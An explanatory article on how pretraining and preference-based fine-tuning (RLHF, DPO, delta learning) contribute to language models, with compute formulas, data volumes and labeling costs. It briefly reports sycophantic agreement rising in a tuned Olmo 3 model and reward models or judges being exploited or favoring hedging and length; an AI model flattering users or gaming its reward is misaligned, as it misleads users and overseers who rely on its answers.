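# Data and compute in pretraining and in preference-based fine-tuning of language models

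## What are pretraining and preference-based fine-tuning?

Pretraining and preference-based fine-tuning are two stages in making a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. In preference-based fine-tuning (preference tuning for short), they train it further on judgements about which of several answers to a prompt is better. Some of these judgements come from people and the rest from other models. There is far less preference data than pretraining text, but preference tuning changes much of what a user notices. Researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes to a chatbot's helpfulness and honesty.

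### One prompt, two models

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text because that is all it has been trained to do. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, gives the name George W. Bush and then keeps going, mentioning the governor of Florida, John McCain's later defeat, a deadline in a gambling law, and an unrelated international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, writes two sentences, stating that Bush was president in 2006 and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009. Both models give the right name, but only the tuned one responds to the prompt as a question and stops after answering it.

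Sometimes the base model doesn't answer the question. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked two OpenAI models what a list named C was for in a short program. GPT-3, a base model from 2020, wrote four multiple-choice options. InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, explained in prose that the list holds binomial coefficients, which the researchers admit is not quite correct. They picked this prompt to show the contrast, and GPT-3 did answer the question in about half of its attempts. GPT-3 therefore had the ability before tuning, but users could not rely on it. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the public announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI wrote that tuning "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had.

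### What pretraining optimizes

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages whose 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. The vocabulary had 50,257 different tokens. The model is a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given the tokens so far, the parameters determine how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next.

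Training changes the parameters so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ, the quantity to minimize is the next-token loss:

loss = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the training software shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

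The pretraining loss does not measure truth or usefulness. A model lowers its loss by predicting false statements that are common on the web, or by following a quiz question with more quiz questions if they tend to appear together. Ouyang and colleagues call this objective misaligned because predicting a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

### The usual order of stages

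*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of developing a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The version with 32 billion parameters was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar material.

Mid-training came next, on 100 billion tokens. The team chose its best pretraining text for this and added mathematics and code problems, questions with answers, and examples of instructions and step-by-step reasoning. It then used another 100 billion tokens, rich in long documents, to extend the length of text the model can handle. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term "mid-training" reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. It has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically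 with more specialized data than pretraining and more data than post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual aims as mathematics, coding, reasoning and long texts. Sources also differ on which stage mid-training belongs to. Ettinger and colleagues count it as part of making the base model, whereas Lambert at one point lists it among the techniques of post-training.

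Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on prompts paired with example answers, still using the next-token loss. As Lambert explains, developers leave the prompt tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions. They also put every conversation into a fixed format, with special markers that separate the user's words from the model's.

Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons between whole answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model one answer to imitate, token by token, while a comparison also shows what to avoid. Developers either train a separate reward model to score answers and then tune the language model towards high scores (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or train the language model directly on pairs of compared answers, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO).

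The last stage in the Olmo 3 sequence is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model generates answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes answers like those that pass more probable. The program might compare a result with the known solution or run tests on a piece of code. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines RLVR as replacing the learned reward model in RLHF with a fixed, rule-based verifier. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste using a learned judge, and RLVR teaches judgement using a program. However, the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 also included general chat, where no program can determine which answer is right.

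Nor does everyone keep to this order. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 in a sequence that Lambert sets out in detail:

1. SFT on more than 100,000 samples of reasoning.
2. Large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems.
3. A further round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, drawn largely from the model's own better answers.
4. Reinforcement learning that mixed automatic checks with reward models for general preferences.

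Preference judgements thus entered in the last stage, which also used checkable answers. Recipes have become more varied because, by 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models and then merging their skills into one. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten.

### Post-training is wider than preference tuning

Post-training means all the training that follows pretraining: SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The difference between post-training and preference tuning hardly mattered in early 2023, because the field focused mainly on RLHF, but most disagreements about cost now come from confusing the two terms.

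Two different figures are both quoted for the compute used in "post-training". OpenAI stated in 2022 that tuning InstructGPT, which included supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert puts DeepSeek R1's share at about 5%, but that figure measures reinforcement learning, mainly on checkable answers. The two figures are compatible because they measure different kinds of training. Applying the InstructGPT share to a reasoning model of 2026 would greatly underestimate its post-training compute. Counting all of a reasoning model's post-training compute as preference tuning would overestimate how much preference tuning uses.

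### A short history

Preference learning began outside language in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues had people compare short stretches of behaviour by simulated robots and by programs playing Atari games. They trained a reward predictor on these choices, then trained the robots and programs to score well on it. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, and in 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used it to train models that summarize text. InstructGPT extended it to instructions of almost any kind, and in January 2022 OpenAI made the tuned models the default for its paying developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year and said it had used the same training method, with slight differences in data collection. DPO followed in 2023. Lambert and others introduced the name RLVR with Tülu 3 in the autumn of 2024, and DeepSeek R1 made the method famous soon afterwards.

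### How to count the cost of training

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication or an addition. The totals are so large that many papers instead use the petaflop/s-day, which is a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second for 24 hours, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

A simple rule gives the FLOP for a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

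Kaplan and colleagues used it in 2020, and *CWM* (2025) contains a short derivation. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training then works backwards through the model to find how the loss depends on each parameter and on each intermediate input. These two calculations each take about as much compute as the prediction, so together they add 4 FLOP per parameter per token.

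GPT-3 is a good check on the formula. It has about 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 converts this to 3,646 petaflop/s-days. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP and 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The small gap comes from rounding the parameter count up from 174.6 billion.

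The rule counts only the parameters used to process a given token, so for a model that activates a fraction of its parameters at a time, the active number is the one to use. It also ignores attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention typically took less than 10% of the compute for the models in the GPT-3 paper, but its share grows with the length of the text. Together, the formulas of *CWM* and Kaplan and colleagues imply that attention adds a fraction of roughly S/(12d) to the rule's estimate, where S is the number of tokens the model reads at once and d is the width of its layers. For a standard model 5,000 units wide, the rule would miss half of the compute at 60,000 tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate answers before it can train on them, and the factor of 6 leaves out the compute this takes.

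A GPU-hour is one accelerator chip in use for one hour, regardless of how much arithmetic it does. It is the unit most directly tied to money. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 1.38 million GPU-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 an hour, including time lost to crashes and time for testing. Converting GPU-hours into FLOP requires the speed of the actual run. In pretraining, each chip processed 1,960 tokens a second, which by the rule comes to about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. At that pace, a petaflop/s-day takes roughly 64 GPU-hours.

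### Helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Helpfulness is the degree to which a model does what the user is trying to get done, which includes following explicit instructions and working out unstated ones. Ouyang and colleagues measured it mainly by asking paid labelers which answer they preferred. They point out that this method has a weakness, because the labelers had not written the prompts and had to guess what the user had in mind.

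Truthfulness concerns the world. A statement is truthful if it is true. Honesty concerns the relation between a model's statements and what the model internally represents as true. The two can come apart. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception and repeats it is untruthful but honest, while one that drops a correct answer to agree with a mistaken user is probably neither. (Researchers call that last habit sycophancy.)

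Honesty is by far the harder of the two to measure. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that a test would have to compare the model's output with its "belief" about the correct answer, and that they had no way to read beliefs out of a black box. They measured truthfulness instead. One test counted how often a model made things up in tasks such as summarization, where the answer should draw only on the supplied text. The other used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. In one of the paper's examples, InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It offered several theories and attributed some of them to "experts". The answer is plainly untruthful, but whether it is also dishonest depends on whether the model internally represented the premise as false, which can't be determined from the output alone.

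Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of a thousand answers, about 800 of them are right. Testing this requires only the model's confidence and an answer key, so it avoids the question of what the model believes. A model can be overconfident or underconfident. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. They suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model may have learned to favor hedging.

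## How is preference tuning added to a pretrained model?

In the classic form of RLHF, developers make several copies of the pretrained weights. One copy generates answers, one scores them, and one stays unchanged for comparison. InstructGPT is the easiest example to follow because OpenAI described each copy's starting model and training settings. Most later methods remove or replace part of InstructGPT's procedure.

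### From a base model to ranked answers

The procedure begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of GPT-3 on answers that labelers wrote. For the model that later entered reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues made two passes over these answers and mixed in 10% pretraining text, because this helped at that stage. The SFT model responds to prompts, so people can sensibly compare its answers.

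A labeler then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking collects comparisons quickly, since nine answers give 36 pairs. Most of the answers came from SFT models, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Developers can repeat the cycle as often as they like, collecting new comparisons of the latest model's answers and training on them.

### Training the reward model

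The reward model is a pretrained model with a new last layer. The old layer produced a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the new one produces a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even when tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because larger reward models took more compute and were sometimes unstable in training. They started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language tasks, but starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model worked about as well. In all of these cases, the model can already read the prompt and the answer because of pretraining, so the comparisons only have to teach it which answers deserve higher scores.

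The scores become probabilities through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference of 1 implies a probability of 0.73 that a labeler prefers A. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. Training adjusts the scores more strongly in the second case, pushing them towards the opposite order. For each prompt, Ouyang and colleagues averaged this loss over all the pairs in the ranking. They kept those pairs together in one training batch because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs and treated each as a separate example.

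The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. The researchers fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the labelers' own written answers averaged zero.

A reward model can only be as consistent as the judgements it is trained on. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When the researchers trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the labelers and tested them on the rest, the models predicted the unseen labelers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training group. The models had therefore learned something more general than the preferences of the labelers they were trained on, but they still predicted many individual choices incorrectly.

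### Tuning the model against the reward

The model that writes the answers, called the policy in reinforcement learning, starts as a copy of the SFT model. A second copy stays frozen as the reference. InstructGPT also needed a value function, a network that started as a copy of the reward model and predicts the final score of an unfinished answer. All four networks, including the reward model, therefore get their knowledge of language from pretraining.

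In each round, the policy writes an answer to a customer's prompt and the reward model scores it. Choosing a token is a discrete step, so the training software can't backpropagate from the score to the policy's parameters as it does from the next-token loss. Instead, it uses a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO makes the tokens of an answer more probable if the answer scored above the value function's estimate and less probable if it scored below. It also limits how much one update can change the probabilities.

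The full objective has three terms:

objective = average of r(x, y) − β × average of log[p(y | x) / q(y | x)] + γ × average of log p(pretraining text)

Here p is the probability under the policy and q is the probability under the reference. The first two averages are over the policy's own answers, and the third is over text from GPT-3's pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

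The middle term is the KL penalty. If the policy makes an answer 22,000 times as probable as the reference does, the logarithm is 10 and the penalty is 0.2. The change is worthwhile only if the answer's score is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

Removing each term causes a different problem:

- **No reward.** The policy has no reason to move towards better answers. The KL penalty holds it at the SFT model, while the pretraining term pulls it back towards ordinary web text.
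- **No KL penalty.** The policy drifts towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where high scores mean little. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty keeps answers varied and stops the model from collapsing onto a few that score well. Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings were poor with β at 0 and also with β at 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. They ran this test with pretraining text in the mix, so the pretraining term does not make the KL penalty unnecessary.
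- **No pretraining text.** The model gets worse at tasks that preference tuning doesn't cover.

The loss of ability was large for the 175-billion-parameter model. These scores are from tests with a few worked examples in the prompt, and higher is better:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF without pretraining text | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
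| DROP (questions that need reasoning over a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (picking a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Including pretraining text in the tuning did not fully restore performance. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, while the model tuned this way scored 15.2. Reinforcement learning can't explain most of that drop, since a model with only supervised fine-tuning scored 15.8.

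Ouyang and colleagues found a setting for mixing in pretraining text that reversed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP with little reduction in reward. Strengthening the KL penalty, which seems simpler and also keeps the model close to where it started, worked less well. They tested this on their 1.3-billion-parameter model by removing the pretraining term, using the original GPT-3 as the reference, and raising β in steps to 2.0, 100 times the default. Scores on the two benchmarks never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply.

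The KL penalty and the pretraining term probably have different effects because they act on different text. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference only on answers to customers' prompts, and questions about a supplied passage made up only 2.6% of those prompts in the reward-model data. A model can stay close to GPT-3 on customers' prompts and still change elsewhere. The pretraining term acts on a broad sample of other text. The experiment shows that staying close to the base model on the tuning prompts is not enough to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. However, it covered only one small model and two benchmarks, which is too little to show that every preference-tuned model needs pretraining text.

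### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to pursue the reward and the KL penalty without training a reward model or running reinforcement learning. Their derivation starts with the first two terms of the RLHF objective:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β log[p(y | x) / q(y | x)]

For any reward, there is an exact formula for the best policy:

best p(y | x) = q(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

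The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the number that makes the results add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer, so the formula is of little direct use. However, it can be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[best p(y | x) / q(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the policy under training in place of the best policy gives the DPO loss:

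loss = −log σ(β log[p(chosen) / q(chosen)] − β log[p(rejected) / q(rejected)])

This is the reward-model loss with scores computed from the policy's own probabilities. At the start, the policy and reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. With β at 0.1, the difference in implied reward is 0.5, the implied probability of preferring the chosen answer is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly have the most influence on each update. When the researchers removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

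DPO needs half as many networks during training as the InstructGPT procedure:

| Network | Starting weights | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | SFT model | trained | trained |
| Reference | SFT model | frozen | frozen |
| Reward model | pretrained or SFT model with a new last layer | trained beforehand, then frozen | none |
| Value function | reward model | trained | none |

The methods also differ in when answers are generated. InstructGPT's policy generated 256,000 answers during reinforcement learning, and the reward model scored each one. DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, whose answers a model has to generate before training.

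DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but they can give different results when trained on limited data. RLHF can score new mistakes as the policy starts to make them, while DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO on controlling sentiment, summarizing and simple dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Those results established DPO as a serious alternative but did not show how the methods compare on much larger models. DPO also leaves out InstructGPT's pretraining term, so its derivation offers no protection against the drops in benchmark scores that the KL penalty failed to prevent.

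### Why the procedure needs a pretrained start

An untrained model has random weights and gives every token roughly the same probability. With GPT-3's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the chance that it writes one particular 20-token answer is about 1 in 10^94. Even if 10^24 answers were acceptable, the chance of writing any of them would be about 1 in 10^70. A labeler comparing two samples would see only gibberish and have no reason to prefer either. The reward model would then be trained on noise, and reinforcement learning would have no good answers to make more probable.

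The reinforcement learning code for Olmo 3 shows the same problem on a small scale. It generates a group of answers to each prompt and trains on the differences between their rewards. Ettinger and colleagues discard any group whose rewards are all identical, because it provides no training signal. The model therefore learns nothing from a prompt when every answer in the group fails.

DPO does not avoid the difficulty, even though another model can write the pairs. Its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other, so a model can reduce the loss by making the rejected answer much less probable, without learning to write the chosen one. In some DPO runs on pretrained models, the probabilities of both answers fell. Each comparison also shows only which answer is better. That is at most one bit of information, which is very little for learning a language.

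*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference model as a prior that keeps training close to the model that produced plausible language. This fits the DPO formula, in which the best policy is a reweighted version of the reference model. The argument against starting from random weights is based on this reasoning and the arithmetic of sampling, not on an experiment.

Supervised fine-tuning is easier to skip. Ettinger and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning directly on the Olmo 3 base model, and its mathematics scores rose steeply within a couple of hundred steps. However, when they compared two early versions of the base model, the one whose mid-training contained too little reasoning data did not learn to write longer chains of reasoning.

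### Judgements from people and from models

The human preferences used to train InstructGPT were the judgments of about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired to write and rank answers. OpenAI chose them with a screening test, gave them detailed instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. To save money, it had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. The results depended on the instructions as well as the people. During training, labelers put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation the researchers asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness.

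AI feedback replaces some of these people with a language model. Rafailov and colleagues describe an early version in which people write a rubric and a model uses it to label answers for qualities such as harmlessness. The best-known example is constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model criticizes and revises its own answers using a list of written principles, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and developers train the reward model on its choices. Reinforcement learning with such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). People still decide what counts as better, but by writing principles instead of labeling each pair.

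Many open models use a simpler method, in which a strong model judges the answers. For Tülu 3, several models answered each prompt and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer the rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that the judging cost about $10,000. Model judges have their own biases. Ettinger and colleagues found that their GPT judge tended to favor longer answers, so for chat they removed pairs in which the two answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens.

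### Delta learning

Geng and colleagues asked whether preference tuning needs good answers. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if both are worse than what it can already write. SFT on the better answer would then hurt the model, while preference tuning on the pair could help it.

They first tested this with a trivial measure of quality, the number of bold section headings in an answer. A small Llama model wrote 5.9 headings on average. After SFT on answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it averaged 81.1, because it had learned the direction of the difference and extrapolated far beyond the examples. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The results support the hypothesis,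 but they also show that DPO can greatly exaggerate a pattern in its data.

In the more practical test, Geng and colleagues tuned the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3 on pairs of answers from two Qwen models. They used no judge and always treated the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. Tuning raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for tuning on the original data, which GPT-4o had judged. When GPT-4o labeled the Qwen pairs, it also preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time.

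A proof for logistic regression, a far simpler model, suggests why this works. The DPO-like update moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. On average, the difference between the teachers points towards the correct answer, even when copying either of them would make the student worse. The teachers' mistakes can still harm the student if they reinforce its own, but the proof shows that this is unlikely when the model has many dimensions.

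Training a model on pairs of answers that differ in quality doesn't always improve it. Scores rose as the gap between the two answers grew to about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Pairing answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter Qwen models made the tuned model worse. Geng and colleagues suspect this happened because both answers were much better than the model's own, so it learned from DPO to avoid good behaviour.

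Olmo 3 put the method to use. Further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made its reasoning model worse, but the same kind of answers became useful when the team paired them with answers from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B. For the chat version, the team combined these pairs with GPT-judged ones. Tests on a 7-billion-parameter model compared the sources of data, using an average over nine benchmarks:

| Preference data | Average score |
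|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| GPT-judged, with newer models writing the answers | 55.4 |
| GPT-judged, with weak models added and the worst answer rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta learning pairs | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and GPT-judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Using newer and better models to write the answers did not improve on the team's older preference data, which scored 55.5, probably because the chosen and rejected answers had become too similar. Making the rejected answers worse solved this problem. However, the combined data had a drawback outside these benchmarks. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically more than twice as often after DPO.

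In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) dispute that a single pair of models can replace a judge and a varied pool. If the same model always writes the chosen answer, its stylistic habits help predict which answer is labeled as chosen. Suppose the larger model writes the chosen answers and uses bullet points in 80% of them, while the smaller model uses them in 30% of its answers. Their formula implies that a program looking only for bullet points could pick the chosen answer 75% of the time. DPO can then reward bullet points instead of quality, and collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't remove the bias.

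The experiments used the prompts from an existing Olmo 2 dataset. A 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average when tuned on the original answers, which came from many models and were ranked by a judge. It lost 0.1 points when tuned on answers from single pairs of models. Six models from other families also did better with the original data. Using answers from more models helped most of the models tested, even without a judge.

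These findings conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who had matched the results of the original preference data on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model. The two groups trained different models and used different benchmarks, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. The Olmo 3 results are compatible with both findings because delta learning pairs worked well alone but better alongside data from a wider range of models. On present evidence, these pairs are an inexpensive way to supplement judged comparisons, but replacing those comparisons with them is risky.

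### Methods in recent models

Developers still use both DPO and RLHF but disagree about when to apply them. The Olmo 3 team runs DPO before reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For the chat version, a DPO stage that favored short answers lowered some benchmark scores at first but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. The team thinks shorter answers made better use of the limited length allowed during reinforcement learning.

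*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, returns to a separate reward model. Its developers chose RLHF over DPO so that the reward model would score answers their own model wrote during training. They used an existing open reward model and collected no new human labels. They ran this stage last to give the model less time to exploit flaws in the reward, and they excluded prompts with complicated instructions because the reward model could not reliably judge the answers.

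Ettinger and colleagues noted in 2025 that most recent open efforts to build reasoning models had skipped preference tuning, because the field saw it mainly as a way to match human tastes. They kept it for their own model because training on preference pairs improved the model even when imitating the better answers in those pairs no longer helped.

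## How much data does each stage need, and of what kind?

Pretraining a language model takes hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, while preference tuning usually takes between 30,000 and 1.5 million judgements. Five well-documented models show how these amounts have changed: InstructGPT (2022), an assistant that Anthropic built before releasing Claude (2022), Meta's Llama 2 Chat (2023), Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025).

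| Model | Pretraining tokens | SFT examples | Preference judgements | Source of judgements | Pretraining tokens per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 300 billion | 13,000 | 33,000 ranked prompts | people | 9 million |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | 400 billion | none | 160,000 pairs | people | 2.5 million |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2 trillion | 28,000 | 1.4 million pairs | people | 1.4 million |
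| Tülu 3 8B | 15 trillion | 940,000 | 270,000 pairs | GPT-4o | 56 million |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 5.9 trillion | about 2 million | 260,000 pairs | GPT-4.1, or a fixed rule | 23 million |

Meta bought far more preference comparisons for Llama 2 than OpenAI or Anthropic had used. The Allen Institute later used about a fifth as many as Meta, while pretraining datasets kept growing.

The InstructGPT row gives the number of ranked prompts. Each yields 6 to 36 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. For reinforcement learning, OpenAI had the policy answer another 31,000 prompts, all from customers and without human labels. Anthropic had no demonstrations to count because it instead trained its model to behave as if it had been given a long prompt of sample conversations.

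Olmo 3's pretraining total appears in different places as 5.5, 5.9 and 6 trillion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues' data mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens, which they sometimes round up to 6 trillion. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on all of it once. The team planned the same for the 32-billion-parameter model but stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens. Mid-training and the long-document stage added another 150 billion tokens for the smaller model.

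SFT datasets have grown more than a hundredfold since InstructGPT, largely because models now write most of the examples. This growth doesn't show that SFT needs that many examples, since Meta's 2023 LIMA experiment used only 1,000.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* describes the 260,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3 7B Instruct. Of these, 125,000 are delta learning pairs from the two Qwen3 models. GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000, with answers from 23 open models, and the remaining 10,000 are longer conversations. If a pair averages about 1,000 tokens, the whole set is roughly 0.005% of the size of the pretraining text.

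Lambert writes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI judgements used to train the latest models is also unknown.

### Found text and commissioned judgements

Most pretraining text exists before anyone plans to train on it. Ettinger and colleagues selected their training mix from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and used that mix for both sizes of Olmo 3. Developers can reuse the same text to train any later model.

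This text looks cheap beside human judgements mainly because developers pay the people who make the judgements but few of the people who wrote the text. Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training sets of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at low wages, the writing would cost at least ten times as much as the training run.

Developers have to order preference judgements, often from a specialist company. Lambert describes a typical contract in which the two sides agree on detailed instructions and the company delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer expects to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones, and hopes to see the data improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. If the training software isn't ready by then, labelers keep comparing answers from models the buyer has little confidence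 in.

Judgements also become less useful as tuning changes the model. A preference pair records which of two particular answers is better, and each model has its own writing style. As that style changes, old pairs cover less of what the model now writes. Developers therefore prefer "on-policy" pairs, which here means that the answers come from the current family of models. Meta collected the Llama 2 comparisons in 14 rounds for this reason. Lambert explains that SFT examples stay useful for longer because developers apply them directly to a base model and the loss does not compare two answers.

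How quickly preference pairs go stale depends on the method. Half of Olmo 3's pairs contain only answers from Qwen models, and those pairs still improved the model. Staleness is probably a greater problem in RLHF, where the reward model has to score the new answers the policy writes during training.

### How often labelers agree

The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers was not unusually low. OpenAI researchers, who were experts, agreed with each other at the same rate when they compared summaries in 2020. Anthropic reported 63% agreement for its 2022 assistant. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

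High agreement does not prove that labels are good. Ouyang and colleagues also hired people who had not taken the screening test, and this group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened group. Labelers can agree because they all prefer longer answers, or disagree because two answers are equally good, and such ties become more common as models improve.

### What human judgements cost

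*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human preference pair costs about $1.30. The estimate is based on a 2022 project in which Anthropic paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for between 39,000 and 45,000 samples. It covers only the crowdworkers' pay, and they were trying to provoke harmful answers, which is a different task from comparing ordinary ones. Actual contracts are larger and include more than labor. Lambert puts a small contract at about $500,000 and says developers have probably spent millions of dollars on judgements that never reached a final model.

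A preference pair costs one or two cents when models both write and judge it. Banerjee and colleagues paid 1.02 cents per pair for helpfulness and 1.94 cents per pair for summaries. Writing the conversations for about 105,000 helpfulness pairs cost $15.56 in total. Judging them cost $1,053 because the judge voted 32 times on each pair to reduce noise. With a single vote, each helpfulness pair would cost less than a twentieth of a cent.

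At these prices, 260,000 pairs, the number used for Olmo 3 7B Instruct, would cost about $340,000 with human labelers and $2,700 with models. Renting the chips to develop Olmo 3 Think 32B cost $2.75 million by its developers' estimate, so even human judgements at crowdworker rates would have raised the total only modestly.

Other researchers conclude that human data costs more than compute. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the 2024 revenue of data-labeling companies with the compute cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The revenue was 3.1 times the compute cost. However, the revenue figure includes every customer and every kind of annotation, of which preference judgements are only a part, while the compute figure includes only the final runs of selected models and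 omits the experiments before them.

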